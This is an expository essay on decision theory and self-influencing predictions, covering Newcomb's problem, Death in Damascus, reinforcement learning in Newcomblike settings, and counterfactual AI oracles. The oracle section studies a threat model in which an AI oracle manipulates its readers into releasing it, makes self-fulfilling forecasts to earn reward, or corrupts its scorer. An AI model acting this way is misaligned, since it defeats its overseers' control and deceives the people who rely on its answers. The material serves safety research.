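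Brian Skyrms began studying this kind of process in the early 1980s, under the name *deliberation dynamics*. *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* (Solomon 2025) describes the steps. The agent calculates the expected utility of each option from her current beliefs. She becomes more confident that she will take the option that looks best, and adjusts her beliefs about the world to fit. She repeats these steps until nothing changes.

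For the man in Damascus, let a be his credence that Death's book says Aleppo. Then:

- staying is worth 10a
- going is worth 9(1 − a) − a = 9 − 10a

Going and staying are equally good when a is 0.45, each worth 4.5. If he considers the book infallible, a is also his credence that he will go to Aleppo. Suppose he starts at 20% and raises this credence three percentage points for each unit by which going looks better than staying. At 20%, going is worth 7 and staying 2, so he moves up to 35%. Further rounds take him to 41%, 43.4% and 44.4%, approaching 45%. If he moved ten points per unit instead, he would jump to 70%, back to 20%, and so on forever. Armendt notes that such steps can oscillate, but that they can be made to settle if the agent reacts less strongly over time.

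Philosophers who accept this picture disagree about what it requires of a rational person. Frank Arntzenius argued in 2008 that an ideally rational person must already be in equilibrium, and that the process only helps us see that one exists. James Joyce argued in 2012 that an agent should use all the relevant information that is freely available. On his view, she isn't ready to choose until she reaches equilibrium, because her own deliberation keeps supplying more information until then. Armendt doesn't require her to reach equilibrium, since thinking takes time and she may have to act sooner. But he notes that all three views can support the same rule of thumb, that people who recognise this sort of problem should just pick one of the options.

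That advice barely helps the man decide where to go, since at 45% the cities are equally good. If he treats this as permission to go to Aleppo, he loses the permission as he becomes more confident that he will go. By the time he is 90% sure, staying is worth 9 to him and going is worth 0. Gallow objects to CDT on these grounds because he thinks permission to do something shouldn't lapse just because somebody acts on it. Armendt agrees that the man will have grounds for regret whatever he does, but doesn't think that makes the choice irrational.

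An estimate of 4.5 is also strange for someone who thinks the book is infallible. *Death in Damascus*, an article on LessWrong, reports an objection that Eliezer Yudkowsky put to Joyce. Suppose the journey is free, so the equilibrium is at 50%. As part of the same decision, the man can buy a ticket for 1 dollar that pays 11 dollars if he survives. At equilibrium he thinks that going to either city would give him an even chance of surviving, so he values the ticket at 5.50 dollars and buys it. But he is certain that he will meet Death wherever he goes, so he should also be certain that the dollar is wasted. A causal theorist can reply that the 50% measures what each journey would bring about, not whether the man will be alive tomorrow, but the ticket pays only if he is alive.

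### Letting a coin decide

An adviser could avoid being predictable by tossing a coin. Suppose Death's book can reflect the odds she uses but not how the coin lands. If she sends the man to Aleppo with probability q, his expected value is 9q if Death is in Damascus and 10 − 11q if Death is in Aleppo. With a fair coin, both are 4.5. He then has an even chance of survival wherever Death is waiting, which no fixed recommendation could give him.

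He may also have reason to disobey the coin. Suppose it sends him to Aleppo, and he thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city. Staying is worth 5 to him and going is worth 4, because of the cost of the journey, so he would rather stay. He is willing to follow the coin whichever way it lands only if he thinks there is a 45% chance that Death is in Aleppo. The odds that protect him against Death therefore differ from the odds that leave him indifferent between the cities, unless the journey is free.

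If the book also predicts the coin, randomising doesn't help. He gets 0 when the coin sends him to Damascus and −1 when it sends him to Aleppo, for an average of −0.5, which is worse than staying. Armendt mentions a version by Paul Weirich in which Death punishes anyone who randomises by interrupting his appointments to find them. Armendt doesn't want to give too much importance to such fanciful cases, but he also warns against solving a decision problem by adding options that it didn't include.

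### Staying in Damascus

Under EDT, he should stay in Damascus. If the book is certain to be right, staying is worth 0 and going is worth −1. If it is right with probability r whichever city he chooses, staying is worth 10(1 − r) and going is worth 9(1 − r) − r, which is always 1 less because of the journey. The recommendation doesn't change as he becomes surer that he will follow it. It also matches the message that had the best results when Death heard the advice first. But it isn't ratifiable, because a man who has decided to stay should expect to do better in Aleppo.

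The answer assumes that the man's act still gives him evidence about the book when he makes his final choice. In the 1980s Jeffrey and Ellery Eells suggested that a reflective agent's act may give her no such evidence because, like the smoker in Price's argument, she already knows her own beliefs and desires. EDT would then agree with CDT in Newcomb's problem.

Skyrms doubted that deliberation would reliably get the agent to that point. With the usual prizes, EDT favours taking one box only if that raises the probability of the million by more than 0.001. Skyrms assumed that this difference shrinks to zero as the agent becomes certain of either choice. While she is undecided, the difference is large, so she moves towards taking one box. As she becomes more certain, the difference falls to 0.001, the two options tie, and she gets stuck, almost certain of taking one box.

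Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, changes one assumption by letting the agent expect the difference to vanish by the end of her deliberation, whether or not she is then certain of her choice. In his model she can start by moving towards one box, but the difference vanishes before she gets stuck there, and she ends up taking both. He concludes that EDT and CDT conflict only if an agent expects not to be fully effective. If the difference vanished in the same way for the man in Damascus, EDT would presumably no longer have a reason to recommend staying, and would have to rely on his current guess about where Death is, as CDT does.

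In *Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions*, Hare and Hedden (2015) say that a theory implies *Decision Dependence* if what a person ought to do sometimes depends on what she believes she will do. This feature makes CDT's advice unstable. They use "ought" relative to a person's beliefs, so a hungry guest ought to eat a delicious-looking snack even if, unknown to her, it is poisoned. Under CDT, a choice between two cities is self-frustrating if Death is waiting in the city she was predicted to choose, because believing she will go to one city gives her reason to go to the other. If a cake is waiting there instead, the choice is self-reinforcing, because believing she will go to a city gives her more reason to go there.

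#### Taking the envelope

Jack Spencer and Ian Wells made the problem harder for CDT by adding a safe option. In their example, which Solomon discusses, an agent can take box A, box B or an envelope containing 40 dollars. A reliable predictor called the Frustrater has already put 100 dollars in the boxes. If he predicted that the agent would take one of the boxes, he put all the money in the other. If he predicted the envelope, he put 50 dollars in each box.

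The boxes hold 100 dollars between them whatever he predicted, so their expected values add up to 100 dollars and at least one must be 50 or more. CDT therefore never recommends the envelope, which holds 40 dollars. But an agent who takes a box will probably find it empty, and Spencer and Wells think she should take the envelope.

Solomon argues that CDT can agree with them if it allows for aversion to risk. He borrows a theory from Lara Buchak, in which an option is worth its worst outcome plus each possible improvement on it, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. With r(p) = p², an even chance of 100 dollars is worth only 25. Suppose the agent gives probability 0.5 to the Frustrater having predicted the envelope, and 0.25 to each box. Box A then has a 75% chance of holding at least 50 dollars and a 25% chance of holding 100, so its value is

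50 × 0.75² + 50 × 0.25² = 31.25

Box B is worth the same, and the envelope is worth 40.

Even so, the envelope isn't ratifiable. If an agent is certain that the Frustrater predicted she would take it, she is also certain that each box holds 50 dollars, so her dislike of risk no longer matters. By Solomon's formula, if she thinks the boxes equally likely and the Frustrater infallible, all three options are worth 40 when she is about 77% confident that she will take the envelope. If she is more confident than that, she prefers a box. An adviser could persuade her to lean strongly towards the envelope, but if she fully believed the advice, she would have a reason to reject it.

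#### Choosing the least unstable option

Other theorists want to keep CDT's focus on what an act brings about but still get a definite answer. Gallow proposed in 2020 that an agent should ignore news that the world is good in ways she can't control, but consider news that her act is in a position to improve it. *Graded Ratifiability* (David James Barnett, 2022) treats ratifiability as a matter of degree, so an agent with no ratifiable option can still prefer one option to another. Abelard Podgorski's *Tournament Decision Theory*, from around the same time, compares options in pairs and bases its verdict on the results.

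A simple measure of an option's instability is how much better the best alternative looks once the agent has decided on that option. A man who has decided to stay in Damascus could gain 9 by leaving. If he has decided to go to Aleppo, he could gain 11 by staying, so staying is less unstable. In the Frustrater's game, someone who has decided on the envelope could gain 10 dollars by switching to a box, while someone who has decided on a box could gain 100 by switching to the other box. An adviser using this measure could recommend staying in Damascus and taking the envelope, but she would have to admit that her client will see a better option as soon as he accepts her recommendation.

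### Advice that both players want to follow

In some situations, a recommendation gives its reader a reason to follow it. Robert Aumann described a large class of these in 1974, when he introduced the *correlated equilibrium*. The standard example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each can swerve or keep going. Each cell lists driver 1's payoff first and driver 2's second.

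| | Driver 2 swerves | Driver 2 keeps going |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Driver 1 swerves | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Driver 1 keeps going | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Without help, the drivers might randomise. If each keeps going with probability 1/3, the other earns an average of 6 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3 = 4.67 by swerving and 7 × 2/3 = 4.67 by not swerving, so neither has a reason to change. This is the game's mixed Nash equilibrium, and the drivers crash one time in nine.

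Now suppose a mediator picks one of the three pairs of actions that avoid a crash, each with probability 1/3, and tells each driver only his own action. Assume both drivers know how she picks, and each expects the other to obey.

- A driver told to keep going knows that the other has been told to swerve. He gets 7 by obeying and 6 by swerving.
- A driver told to swerve thinks it equally likely that the other will swerve or keep going. He gets (6 + 2)/2 = 4 by obeying and (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5 by keeping going.

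Both drivers obey and never crash, and each can expect a payoff of (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5, compared with 4.67 in the mixed equilibrium.

This works only because the mediator speaks to each driver privately. If she publicly told both to swerve, each would expect the other to swerve and could get 7 instead of 6 by keeping going. The drivers would follow a public announcement only if it told exactly one of them to swerve, and if she chose which one with a fair coin, each would average 4.5. When she speaks privately, a driver told to swerve doesn't know what the other was told, so disobeying is too risky.

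Aumann's condition is that every recommendation a player might receive must be his best choice, given what he can infer from it about the others' recommendations. This is Jeffrey's test with the recommendation in place of the decision. The driver told to swerve treats that recommendation as evidence about the other driver, holds the evidence fixed, and compares swerving with driving on. Hyun Song Shin examined this link in 1991 by comparing notions of ratifiability with equilibria in games. Choices drawn from shared probabilities form a correlated equilibrium if each player's decision is evidence about what the others will do and every decision a player might reach is ratifiable.

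Self-endorsing advice exists in chicken because an instruction to keep going is evidence that the other driver will swerve, which makes keeping going the better choice. For the man in Damascus, though, an instruction to go to Aleppo is evidence that Death will be there. A mediator couldn't do much for him even if Death were an ordinary opponent who also took private instructions from her. Death would want them to end up in the same city and the man wouldn't, so any hint about one player's instructions would give the other a reason to disobey. The only arrangement both would accept is to draw the two instructions independently, with a 50% chance of Aleppo for the man and 45% for Death, which leaves the man with the same 4.5 as before.

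A mediator in chicken is also limited to advice the drivers will follow. The two drivers would do best in total if both always swerved, for 6 each, but neither would follow that advice. She can tell both to swerve up to half the time and split the rest equally between the other two pairs, which raises each driver's average to 5.25. A driver told to swerve then gets 4.67 whether he obeys or not. If she told both to swerve any more often, he would do better by keeping going. The navigation service has the same problem. Sending 625 drivers to the tunnel and 375 over the bridge would save drivers an average of more than half a minute each compared with sending 750 to the tunnel, but only if the 375 accepted a journey five minutes longer than everyone else's.

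## When the reader does not reason or act as the adviser assumes

The drivers in the game of chicken disobey a mediator only when they gain by it. People also fail to follow advice that they agree with and fully intend to follow. The self-endorsing standard does not help with such readers, because it selects the act that is best given that the reader will follow the advice.

### Professor Procrastinate

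Holly Smith, then publishing as Holly Goldman, described the standard case in 1978. Jackson and Pargetter's *Oughts, options, and actualism* (1986) gave the best-known version, in which Professor Procrastinate is invited to review a book. The best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review. If he declines, the editor will find someone less suitable. The worst outcome is that he accepts and never writes it, which is what would happen if he accepted. He would be able to write the review but would keep putting it off.

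Cohen and Timmerman (2023), in *Probabilism*, discuss a case with the same structure, in which the three outcomes have these values:

- accept and write: 10
- decline: 0
- accept and don't write: −10

If the professor would write with probability q after accepting, accepting is worth 10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10. An adviser who wants the best result should therefore tell him to accept only if q is above 1/2. At 70%, accepting is worth 4, and at 30% it is worth −4.

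The threshold depends on the stakes. In Cohen and Timmerman's case, a doctor can cure a patient with two injections, but one injection alone harms him. Suppose she has a 10% chance of giving the second injection if she gives the first. If a cure is worth 10 and a single injection would kill him, which is worth −10,000, then starting the treatment is worth 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 10,000 = −8,999, and she should leave him ill but alive. She would have to be about 99.9% likely to finish to justify starting. But if the patient will die tomorrow without treatment, which is worth −9,999, she should start even though she probably won't finish.

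#### What the professor ought to do

*Possibilists* hold that a person ought to do whatever belongs to the best series of acts he can perform over his life. The professor can accept and then write, so he ought to accept. Their best argument is that only his own unwillingness would stop him from writing, and people shouldn't escape a duty by being disposed to neglect it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) gives the extreme example of a murderer who will kill ten people later unless he kills one now. Possibilists say he ought to kill nobody, because he could do that.

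*Actualists* hold that the value of an act depends on what the person would actually do afterwards. On their view, the professor ought to decline, and the murderer ought to kill one person now. Their best argument is that if the professor accepts, as possibilists say he ought to, he brings about the worst outcome. That result is more troubling when a life is at stake, as with Stella's patient.

*Portmore on Possibilism* (2009), a blog post defending actualism, adds that writing the review isn't among the professor's present options. Today he can only accept or decline, and it would be wishful thinking to ignore what he is likely to do next month. If he could do something today that would make him write the review, then under actualism he should do it. So actualism excuses only the failings he can't prevent when he chooses.

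In Jackson and Pargetter's own version of actualism, the professor ought to decline, and he also ought to accept and write, although he can't do both. They answer, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, that he can still avoid doing anything wrong. His only reason to decline is that he wouldn't write after accepting, and that would no longer be true if he did accept and write. The advice to decline therefore depends on a forecast of the professor's own choice, and he could make that forecast false by himself.

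Cohen and Timmerman reject the assumption, usually shared by both sides, that there is a fact about what the professor would freely do. They think there can only be a probability, and that he ought to do whatever has the highest expected value given it. With the values above, he ought to accept if q is above 1/2. They argue that this avoids the main objections to both views. But if he became lazier and q fell from 60% to 40%, he would no longer have a duty to accept, so the possibilists' complaint seems to apply to this view too.

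#### What to tell him

Actualists have also appealed to advice. A friend who knows the professor well should tell him to decline, which suggests that he ought to decline. Possibilists can agree that she should say this but deny that it settles what he ought to do. The friend's duty depends on the best that she herself can do, and she can't make him write. Fred Feldman supported this reply with the example of an ornery child who always does the opposite of what he is told. If hundreds of lives depend on the child turning right, nobody should tell him to turn right, even though that is what he ought to do.

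The blog post argues in reply that the friend could be sincere. A well-meaning onlooker who knew the professor's habits and saw him accept would be exasperated by his decision, whatever anyone had told him.

An adviser who cares only about results doesn't need to settle this dispute, since both sides agree that she should say "decline" if he won't write. The dispute matters more if she also wants to speak truthfully. If possibilists are right, "you ought to decline" is false but useful, like the doctor's exaggerated figure for the risk of a heart attack. She could instead say, "Accept and write it, but decline if you aren't going to write it." Possibilists can endorse this, because they allow that a person has a *conditional* obligation to do the next best thing if he won't do the best.

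Conditional advice leaves the professor to predict his own behaviour, and he may be bad at it. If he thinks he is 80% likely to write the review when the true figure is 20%, he will expect accepting to be worth 6, but its expected value is −6. The adviser may have a more accurate estimate, but telling him could change what he does. He might write the review to prove her wrong, or take her low estimate as an excuse not to.

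The value of q can also depend on the rest of her message. Suppose he would write with probability 0.4 if she said only "accept and write", and 0.65 if she added "and send me a draft by Friday". Accepting is worth −2 after the first message and 3 after the second. Before advising him to decline, she should compare that advice with messages that make him more likely to write.

### Advice about Newcomb's problem

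Other readers always carry out their decisions, but don't decide in the way the adviser would. Suppose an adviser favours taking one box in Newcomb's problem, and her reader follows CDT. Without advice the reader would take both boxes, and a 99% reliable predictor would probably leave the opaque box empty. Whether the adviser can help the reader get the million dollars depends on when she speaks and what the predictor knew about her. The table gives the average winnings, in dollars, of a reader who was going to take both boxes but now follows her advice.

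| When the reader hears the advice | Told "one box" | Told "both boxes" | Can the advice change what is in the box? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the prediction | 990,000 | 11,000 | Yes |
| After the prediction, unforeseen | 10,000 | 11,000 | No |
| After the prediction, foreseen | 990,000 | 11,000 | No, but it is evidence of what is there |

Advice given *before* the prediction can cause the million to be there, because the predictor examines a reader who has already heard it. An adviser who follows CDT would also say "one box" at this stage. But a reader who follows CDT may hear this advice and still take both boxes when the time comes. If she would, the predictor will foresee it and leave the box empty.

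The adviser has to change the reader's later choice. She could suggest that the reader sign a contract to pay a friend 2,000 dollars if the reader takes both boxes. Taking both would then leave the reader 1,000 dollars worse off than taking one, whatever the opaque box contains, so CDT would recommend taking one. The reader would be glad to sign, because signing raises her expected winnings from 11,000 dollars to 990,000.

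Now suppose that the predictor examined the reader yesterday, without knowing that an adviser would speak to her today. The advice can affect only the reader's choice. The predictor examined someone who was going to take both boxes, so she has a 1% chance of getting a million dollars whichever choice she now makes. If the adviser persuades her to take one box, she loses 1,000 dollars without improving that chance.

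If the predictor did not foresee the advice, an adviser who favours one box because of EDT should recommend taking both. A choice that results from unforeseen advice is not evidence about the prediction, unless the reader's willingness to listen is a sign of something the predictor saw in her. A reader who had planned to take one box would therefore gain 1,000 dollars if unforeseen advice persuaded her to take both.

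The hardest case is when the adviser speaks after the prediction, but the predictor foresaw what she would say and how the reader would respond. Readers who hear "one box" and obey then nearly always find the million. The adviser still can't put the million there by speaking, and she has a Newcomb's problem of her own. Under EDT she should say "one box", because saying it is evidence that the million is there. Under CDT she should say "both", because the reader then gets 1,000 dollars more, whatever the prediction was. A CDT adviser who expected to be in this position would want to commit herself, before the prediction was made, to saying "one box".

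The reader also has to follow her advice for it to help. If a firm follower of CDT would take both boxes even after being told to take one, the predictor has probably foreseen this and left the opaque box empty.

### An overseer who scores the choice

The contract worked because it gave the reader a new reason to take one box, without changing her decision theory. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, examines a more general arrangement, in which an agent cares only about the score an overseer gives it for its choice. He calls such an agent *approval-directed*, a term from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. He intends it as a model of reinforcement learning, in which developers train a system by giving it numerical rewards for its actions. The overseer in the model represents the reward function.

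The overseer scores an act by how much money, or something else she values, she expects to result from it. She conditions on the act if she uses EDT and treats it as an intervention if she uses CDT. The agent uses its own decision theory, which may disagree with hers, to work out which act will earn the higher score.

An overseer who follows CDT has to choose between estimating the agent's winnings accurately and rewarding the choice she thinks is right. After the agent has taken both boxes, she agrees with an overseer who follows EDT that it probably got only 1,000 dollars. But if she uses that estimate as the score, she will encourage the agent to take one box, which she considers a mistake.

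Suppose that the predictor is 90% reliable and that the overseer sees only which boxes the agent took. The money goes secretly towards something she values. If she uses EDT, her scores are:

- one box: 0.9 × 1,000,000 = 900,000
- both boxes: 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000

If she uses CDT, she gives the million the same probability whatever the agent did. If that probability is 50%, she scores taking one box at 500,000 and taking both at 501,000.

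These scores depend only on the act, and the act causes the score. So even an agent that follows CDT will take one box, to get a score of 900,000 instead of 101,000. It doesn't matter if the agent doubts that its choice can affect the opaque box, because it isn't trying to get the money. The overseer's theory therefore determines what the agent does.

If she counts the money before giving a score, she no longer needs a theory to estimate the amount, and the score is the payoff. The agent then faces the ordinary Newcomb's problem, and its own theory determines its choice. It takes one box if it follows EDT and both if it follows CDT.

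| Overseer's theory | Agent's theory | Overseer sees only the act | Overseer sees the payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EDT | EDT | one box | one box |
| EDT | CDT | one box | both boxes |
| CDT | EDT | both boxes | one box |
| CDT | CDT | both boxes | both boxes |

Oesterheld proves that the same pattern holds in general. His proof relies on the fact that nobody can expect further evidence to move her estimate in a particular direction. Let U be the amount of what the overseer values, a the act, and O whatever she observes before she gives a score. If she and the agent both use EDT, the agent's expected score for a is

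E[ E[U | a, O] | a ] = E[U | a]

The inner term is the score she would give after each possible observation, and averaging it over the observations gives the ordinary expected value under EDT. If she could learn nothing more about U from the act once she has observed O, she gives the same scores under CDT as under EDT.

Designers who want the overseer's theory to decide such questions must therefore have her score each act before she learns its result. This will make her scores less accurate, which may slow the agent's learning. Oesterheld concludes that designers need to align the two theories if she bases her scores on both the act and partial information about the result.

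His analysis covers a single decision by an agent that already has beliefs about the world and is known to follow EDT or CDT. In 2019 he left open which theory, if either, describes a system that has learned from rewards.

### Learning from rewards that depend on the policy

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2021) examines the learning process, beginning with the example of self-driving cars. Suppose a car chooses at random each morning between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which it has chosen, so they treat it the same either way, and careful driving may look better because it causes fewer accidents. But if all cars of that type always drive carefully, people will learn to cut in front of them, which will make their journeys longer and remove some of the safety benefit.

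In an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, the reward depends on the situation and the act. In what Bell and colleagues call a *Newcomblike decision process*, the reward can also depend directly on the agent's policy, meaning the probability with which it chooses each act.

In their version of Newcomb's problem, the agent takes one box with probability x, and the predictor fills the opaque box with the same probability. A full opaque box is worth 10 and the other box 5. On average:

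- taking one box earns 10x
- taking both boxes earns 10x + 5
- the policy as a whole earns x × 10x + (1 − x)(10x + 5) = 5 + 5x

The best policy is always to take one box, which earns 10. But at every value of x, taking both earns 5 more than taking one.

Bell and colleagues study *value-based* agents, a common type in reinforcement learning. Such an agent estimates the reward from each act, usually chooses the act with the highest estimate, and occasionally tries the others. Suppose an adviser persuades its developers to start it at x = 0.9, where it averages 9.5. Its estimates will approach 9 for one box and 14 for both, so it will take both more often. The predictor will then fill the box less often, which lowers the reward for either choice, but taking both boxes will still look better by 5. If the agent's behavior settles, it will always take both boxes and earn 5. The benefit of the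 advice doesn't last because the agent credits each act only with its own reward, not with its effect on the predictor.

In general, a value-based agent can settle only on a policy that is ratifiable in the sense of the previous section, meaning that no other act would earn more, given the policy, than those it chooses. The proof assumes that the agent's estimates become accurate if its policy settles, and that it eventually almost always chooses acts with the highest estimates. If the policy settled while some other act earned more, that act would come to have a higher estimate than the chosen ones, and the agent would move away from its policy. Repeated correction leads a forecaster to fixed points in much the same way.

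Several policies can be ratifiable. In one example, the agent plays against an opponent who uses the same policy. Each gets 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. Always choosing B is ratifiable, because an agent that tries A against an opponent who always chooses B gets nothing. The agent could end up always choosing B and get half of what it would get from always choosing A.

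#### Agents that never settle

Bell and colleagues prove that a ratifiable policy always exists if the rewards and the situations that follow an act change continuously with the policy. But the agent may be unable to reach such a policy. In their version of Death in Damascus, travelling carries no penalty, avoiding Death earns 10, and Death goes to each city with the same probability as the agent. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time, which earns 5 on average and is also the best policy.

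An *epsilon-greedy* agent can't adopt that policy. It usually chooses the act with the highest estimate, but a small fraction of the time it tries something else. Suppose that fraction is 10% and Damascus currently looks better. The agent stays there 90% of the time, so Death is usually there too. Staying then earns 1 on average and going to Aleppo earns 9. The estimate for Aleppo rises until the agent switches, and then the same thing happens in Aleppo. Even if the agent spends half its days in each city in the long run, it earns only 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8 a day, because Death always knows which city the agent currently prefers.

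A *softmax* agent does better here because its probabilities depend smoothly on its estimates, so it can choose two acts about equally often. A temperature setting, which developers lower during training, determines how strongly the agent favours the act with the higher estimate. Bell and colleagues tested softmax agents on a variant in which meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0. The best policy, which is also the only ratifiable one, is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time. The agents reliably found it if the temperature fell slowly enough.

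Lowering a softmax agent's temperature slowly doesn't always make it settle on a policy. Bell and colleagues constructed the Repellor Problem, which has three acts and where the only ratifiable policy is to choose each act a third of the time. Close to that policy, choosing an act slightly more often raises its reward, so any small imbalance grows and the agent moves away from the policy. They proved that in this problem, a softmax agent whose temperature falls towards zero will, with probability 1, never settle on any policy.

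An agent that fails to settle may still earn more than it would at the ratifiable policy. Bell and colleagues simulated rock-paper-scissors with a win worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10, against an opponent who uses the agent's own probabilities. The only ratifiable policy is again to play each move with equal probability, which earns an average of (1 + 0 − 10)/3 = −3 per round. In five runs, an epsilon-greedy agent that explored 1% of the time kept changing its favourite move, at longer and longer intervals. Since the opponent had the same favourite, nearly every round was a draw, and the agent's average reward would have been about −0.09. Bell and colleagues suspect that such an agent never settles even on a long-run frequency for each move, but they haven't proved it.

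Other researchers have studied agents that estimate the value of whole policies instead of single acts. In Newcomb's problem, such an agent would compare the 10 it earns by always taking one box with the 5 it earns by always taking both, and choose one box. Bell and colleagues think that learning to predict reward from the policy could in principle avoid the failures they found, but they say it's not yet clear how practical this is. To get the right data for the cars, the company would have to keep each driving style on the road long enough for other drivers to learn what to expect, which a daily random trial wouldn't allow.

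## Asking what would happen if nobody read the answer

A predictor gains from influencing people only if its reward depends on what they do after reading its forecast. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) propose removing that dependence by scoring an oracle only on answers that nobody reads. They call this design the *counterfactual oracle* because it predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer.

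The assumptions are deliberately pessimistic. The oracle may be arbitrarily intelligent, and at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it from confinement, after which it could collect the highest possible reward. If the oracle could still earn rewards after people read its answer, it would give the answer that gets it released.

### Rewarding only the erased answers

Suppose a town council asks an oracle how likely the river is to flood the town this spring. If nobody reads a warning, the probability is 0.3. If the council reads one, it puts up a barrier and the probability falls to 0.05. The council treats any figure above 10% as a warning. The procedure is:

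1. The oracle answers with a probability o, without knowing whether anyone will read it.
2. A random event E, called an *erasure*, happens with a small probability such as 1%.
3. If E doesn't happen, the operators switch the oracle off with a reward of zero, and only then does the council read the answer.
4. If E happens, nobody ever sees the answer. An automatic system records whether the town floods and rewards the oracle using a proper scoring rule.

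Let F be 1 if the town floods and 0 if it doesn't, and let I_E be 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise. The reward is

R = I_E × S(F, o)

where S(F, o) is the score for answering o when the outcome is F. The expected reward for answering o is therefore

P(E) × E[S(F, o) | E]

Answers that the council reads add nothing to this sum because they always score zero. In the erased cases nobody has seen o, so o can't affect the flood, and E(F | E, o) = E(F | E) for every o. With that probability fixed, a proper scoring rule gives the best expected score to the true value, E(F | E), which is 0.3.

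An oracle scored on answers that the council reads would announce 11% rather than 10%. Under the quadratic score, announcing 10% would earn it 0.50 and leave the town without a barrier, while announcing 11% would earn it about 0.90 and make a dry spring nearly certain. No announcement would be correct, since any figure above 10% leads to a 5% risk and any other figure leads to a 30% risk. The counterfactual oracle still has a single best answer in this case.

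*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws the design as two copies of the same world, one where people read the oracle's answer and one where nobody does. The oracle's reward depends only on the second copy, so it has no incentive to influence the first.

The operators have to choose at random which answers to erase. If they erased answers only in dry years, E(F | E) would be the risk in a dry year. The automatic scorer also has to be secure, because an answer that could corrupt the scorer would earn a reward even if nobody read the answer.

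Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When nobody saw its prediction, the companies earned between 0 and 25. When investors and customers saw it, a company earned 70% of what it would have earned otherwise, plus 60% of the predicted profit. The network learned only from predictions that were erased before anyone saw them, and its error on those fell to zero. Its error on published predictions did not. For example, it predicted 6 for a company that then earned 7.8. The only published prediction that would have been right for that company was 10.5.

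The method doesn't need a reward. In *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, Armstrong (2019) describes an oracle that predicts the next observation in a sequence, given a special signal that an erasure has happened. He also suggests running it with and without the signal to see how much a prediction could influence the outcome. For the company above, the prediction would be 6 with the signal and 10.5 without it. But anyone who reads the second prediction is exposed to the influence that an erasure would have prevented.

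### Whether the answer describes the wrong world

Heitzig objects that someone who has read the answer can't be in the situation it describes. Once the council has read "30%", the assumption that nobody reads the answer is false, and the risk is now 5%. He concludes that if the outcome depends on what the reader comes to believe, the answer describes the wrong situation.

The objection is correct about 30% as a forecast, but the council is deciding whether to put up the barrier, and for that it needs to know the risk without one. Suppose a flood would cost 10 million dollars and the barrier costs 1 million. Lowering the risk from 30% to 5% saves 2.5 million on average, so the barrier is worth building. If the council read only "5%", it would expect to lose half a million to flooding and see no reason to spend a million on preventing it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes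 the similar point that people who ask an oracle to identify future risks want its predictions to be self-defeating.

This defence works for the council because it controls the response to the answer, which a resident reading the same answer does not. Suppose she could spend 1,000 dollars on moving belongings worth 10,000 dollars to safety. That is worth doing if the risk is 30%, but not if it is 5%. By the time she decides, the council has put up the barrier, so she needs the 5% figure. A depositor reading a forecast of a bank run is in the same position, because thousands of other people have read it too.

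The defence also depends on the council not putting up a barrier when the answer goes unread. Suppose the council would put one up anyway whenever a gauge upstream shows high water. The risk if nobody reads the answer is then 5%, so the oracle answers 5%. If the council takes this to mean that it doesn't need a barrier this year, the risk rises to 30%. The oracle gives the risk if nobody reads its answer, which can differ from the risk if the council does nothing.

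Some questions are about how readers will react to the answer. "Will depositors panic when they see your forecast?" has no useful answer in a world where they don't see it. Heitzig says a counterfactual design has to set such self-referential questions aside, and he offers his set-valued answers as a way to handle them.

### What erasures cost

The oracle can learn from an erasure only if people go without the answer and live with the result. In the flood example, each erasure raises the risk of a flood by 25 percentage points. To estimate a 30% risk from outcomes alone, with a standard error of 5 points, the oracle would need 84 erasures. Across many similar towns, those erasures would lead to about 21 extra floods. The oracle would learn faster if erasures were more frequent, but each one would still add the same risk. A capable oracle could need far fewer erasures, because it could also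 learn from old flood records.

Someone also has to find out the right answer after an erasure. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example "Will this medical treatment work?" The oracle has an incentive to answer well only if doctors actually test the treatment after an erasure. They therefore restrict the design to questions precise enough for an automatic system to score the answers.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* replaces real erasures with ones that happen only in the oracle's planning model, so no town has to go without a warning. The accuracy of the answer then depends on how well the model predicts what an unwarned town would do.

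Erasures can also change people's behaviour. If the council is used to a yearly figure and sees a blank screen, it may put up the barrier as a precaution. The risk after an erasure is then 5%, so the oracle learns to answer "5%". When the council reads this, it leaves the barrier in storage and faces a 30% risk. The oracle has correctly predicted the risk after an erasure, but this is no longer the risk without a barrier.

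### Choosing from a short list

In Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, people do read the answer that the oracle is scored on. Any safety comes from making the oracle choose from a list of answers that its designers have judged harmless. At the extreme, the list contains only "yes" and "no". A longer list might contain every message shorter than the shortest one the designers think could be dangerous.

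Suppose the oracle is asked which of five companies' shares will do best over the next week. Its reward is (5 − r)/4, where r is the chosen company's final rank, so it gets 1 for naming the best performer, 0.5 for the third best and 0 for the worst.

The list limits what the oracle can say but doesn't prevent self-fulfilling prophecies. Suppose company A would most likely do best if the oracle gave no answer, but naming company C would attract enough buyers to put C first. The oracle would get a higher expected reward by naming C. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that are *top answer preserving*, meaning that the answer with the highest expected reward is the same whether or not the oracle gives an answer.

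Because people act on its answers, this oracle can also give recommendations. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine asking it which of several research projects to fund. The funders fund its pick and another project chosen at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its pick turns out, by whatever measure they like. To get such a recommendation from a counterfactual oracle, they would have to fund projects during erasures, without seeing its choice.

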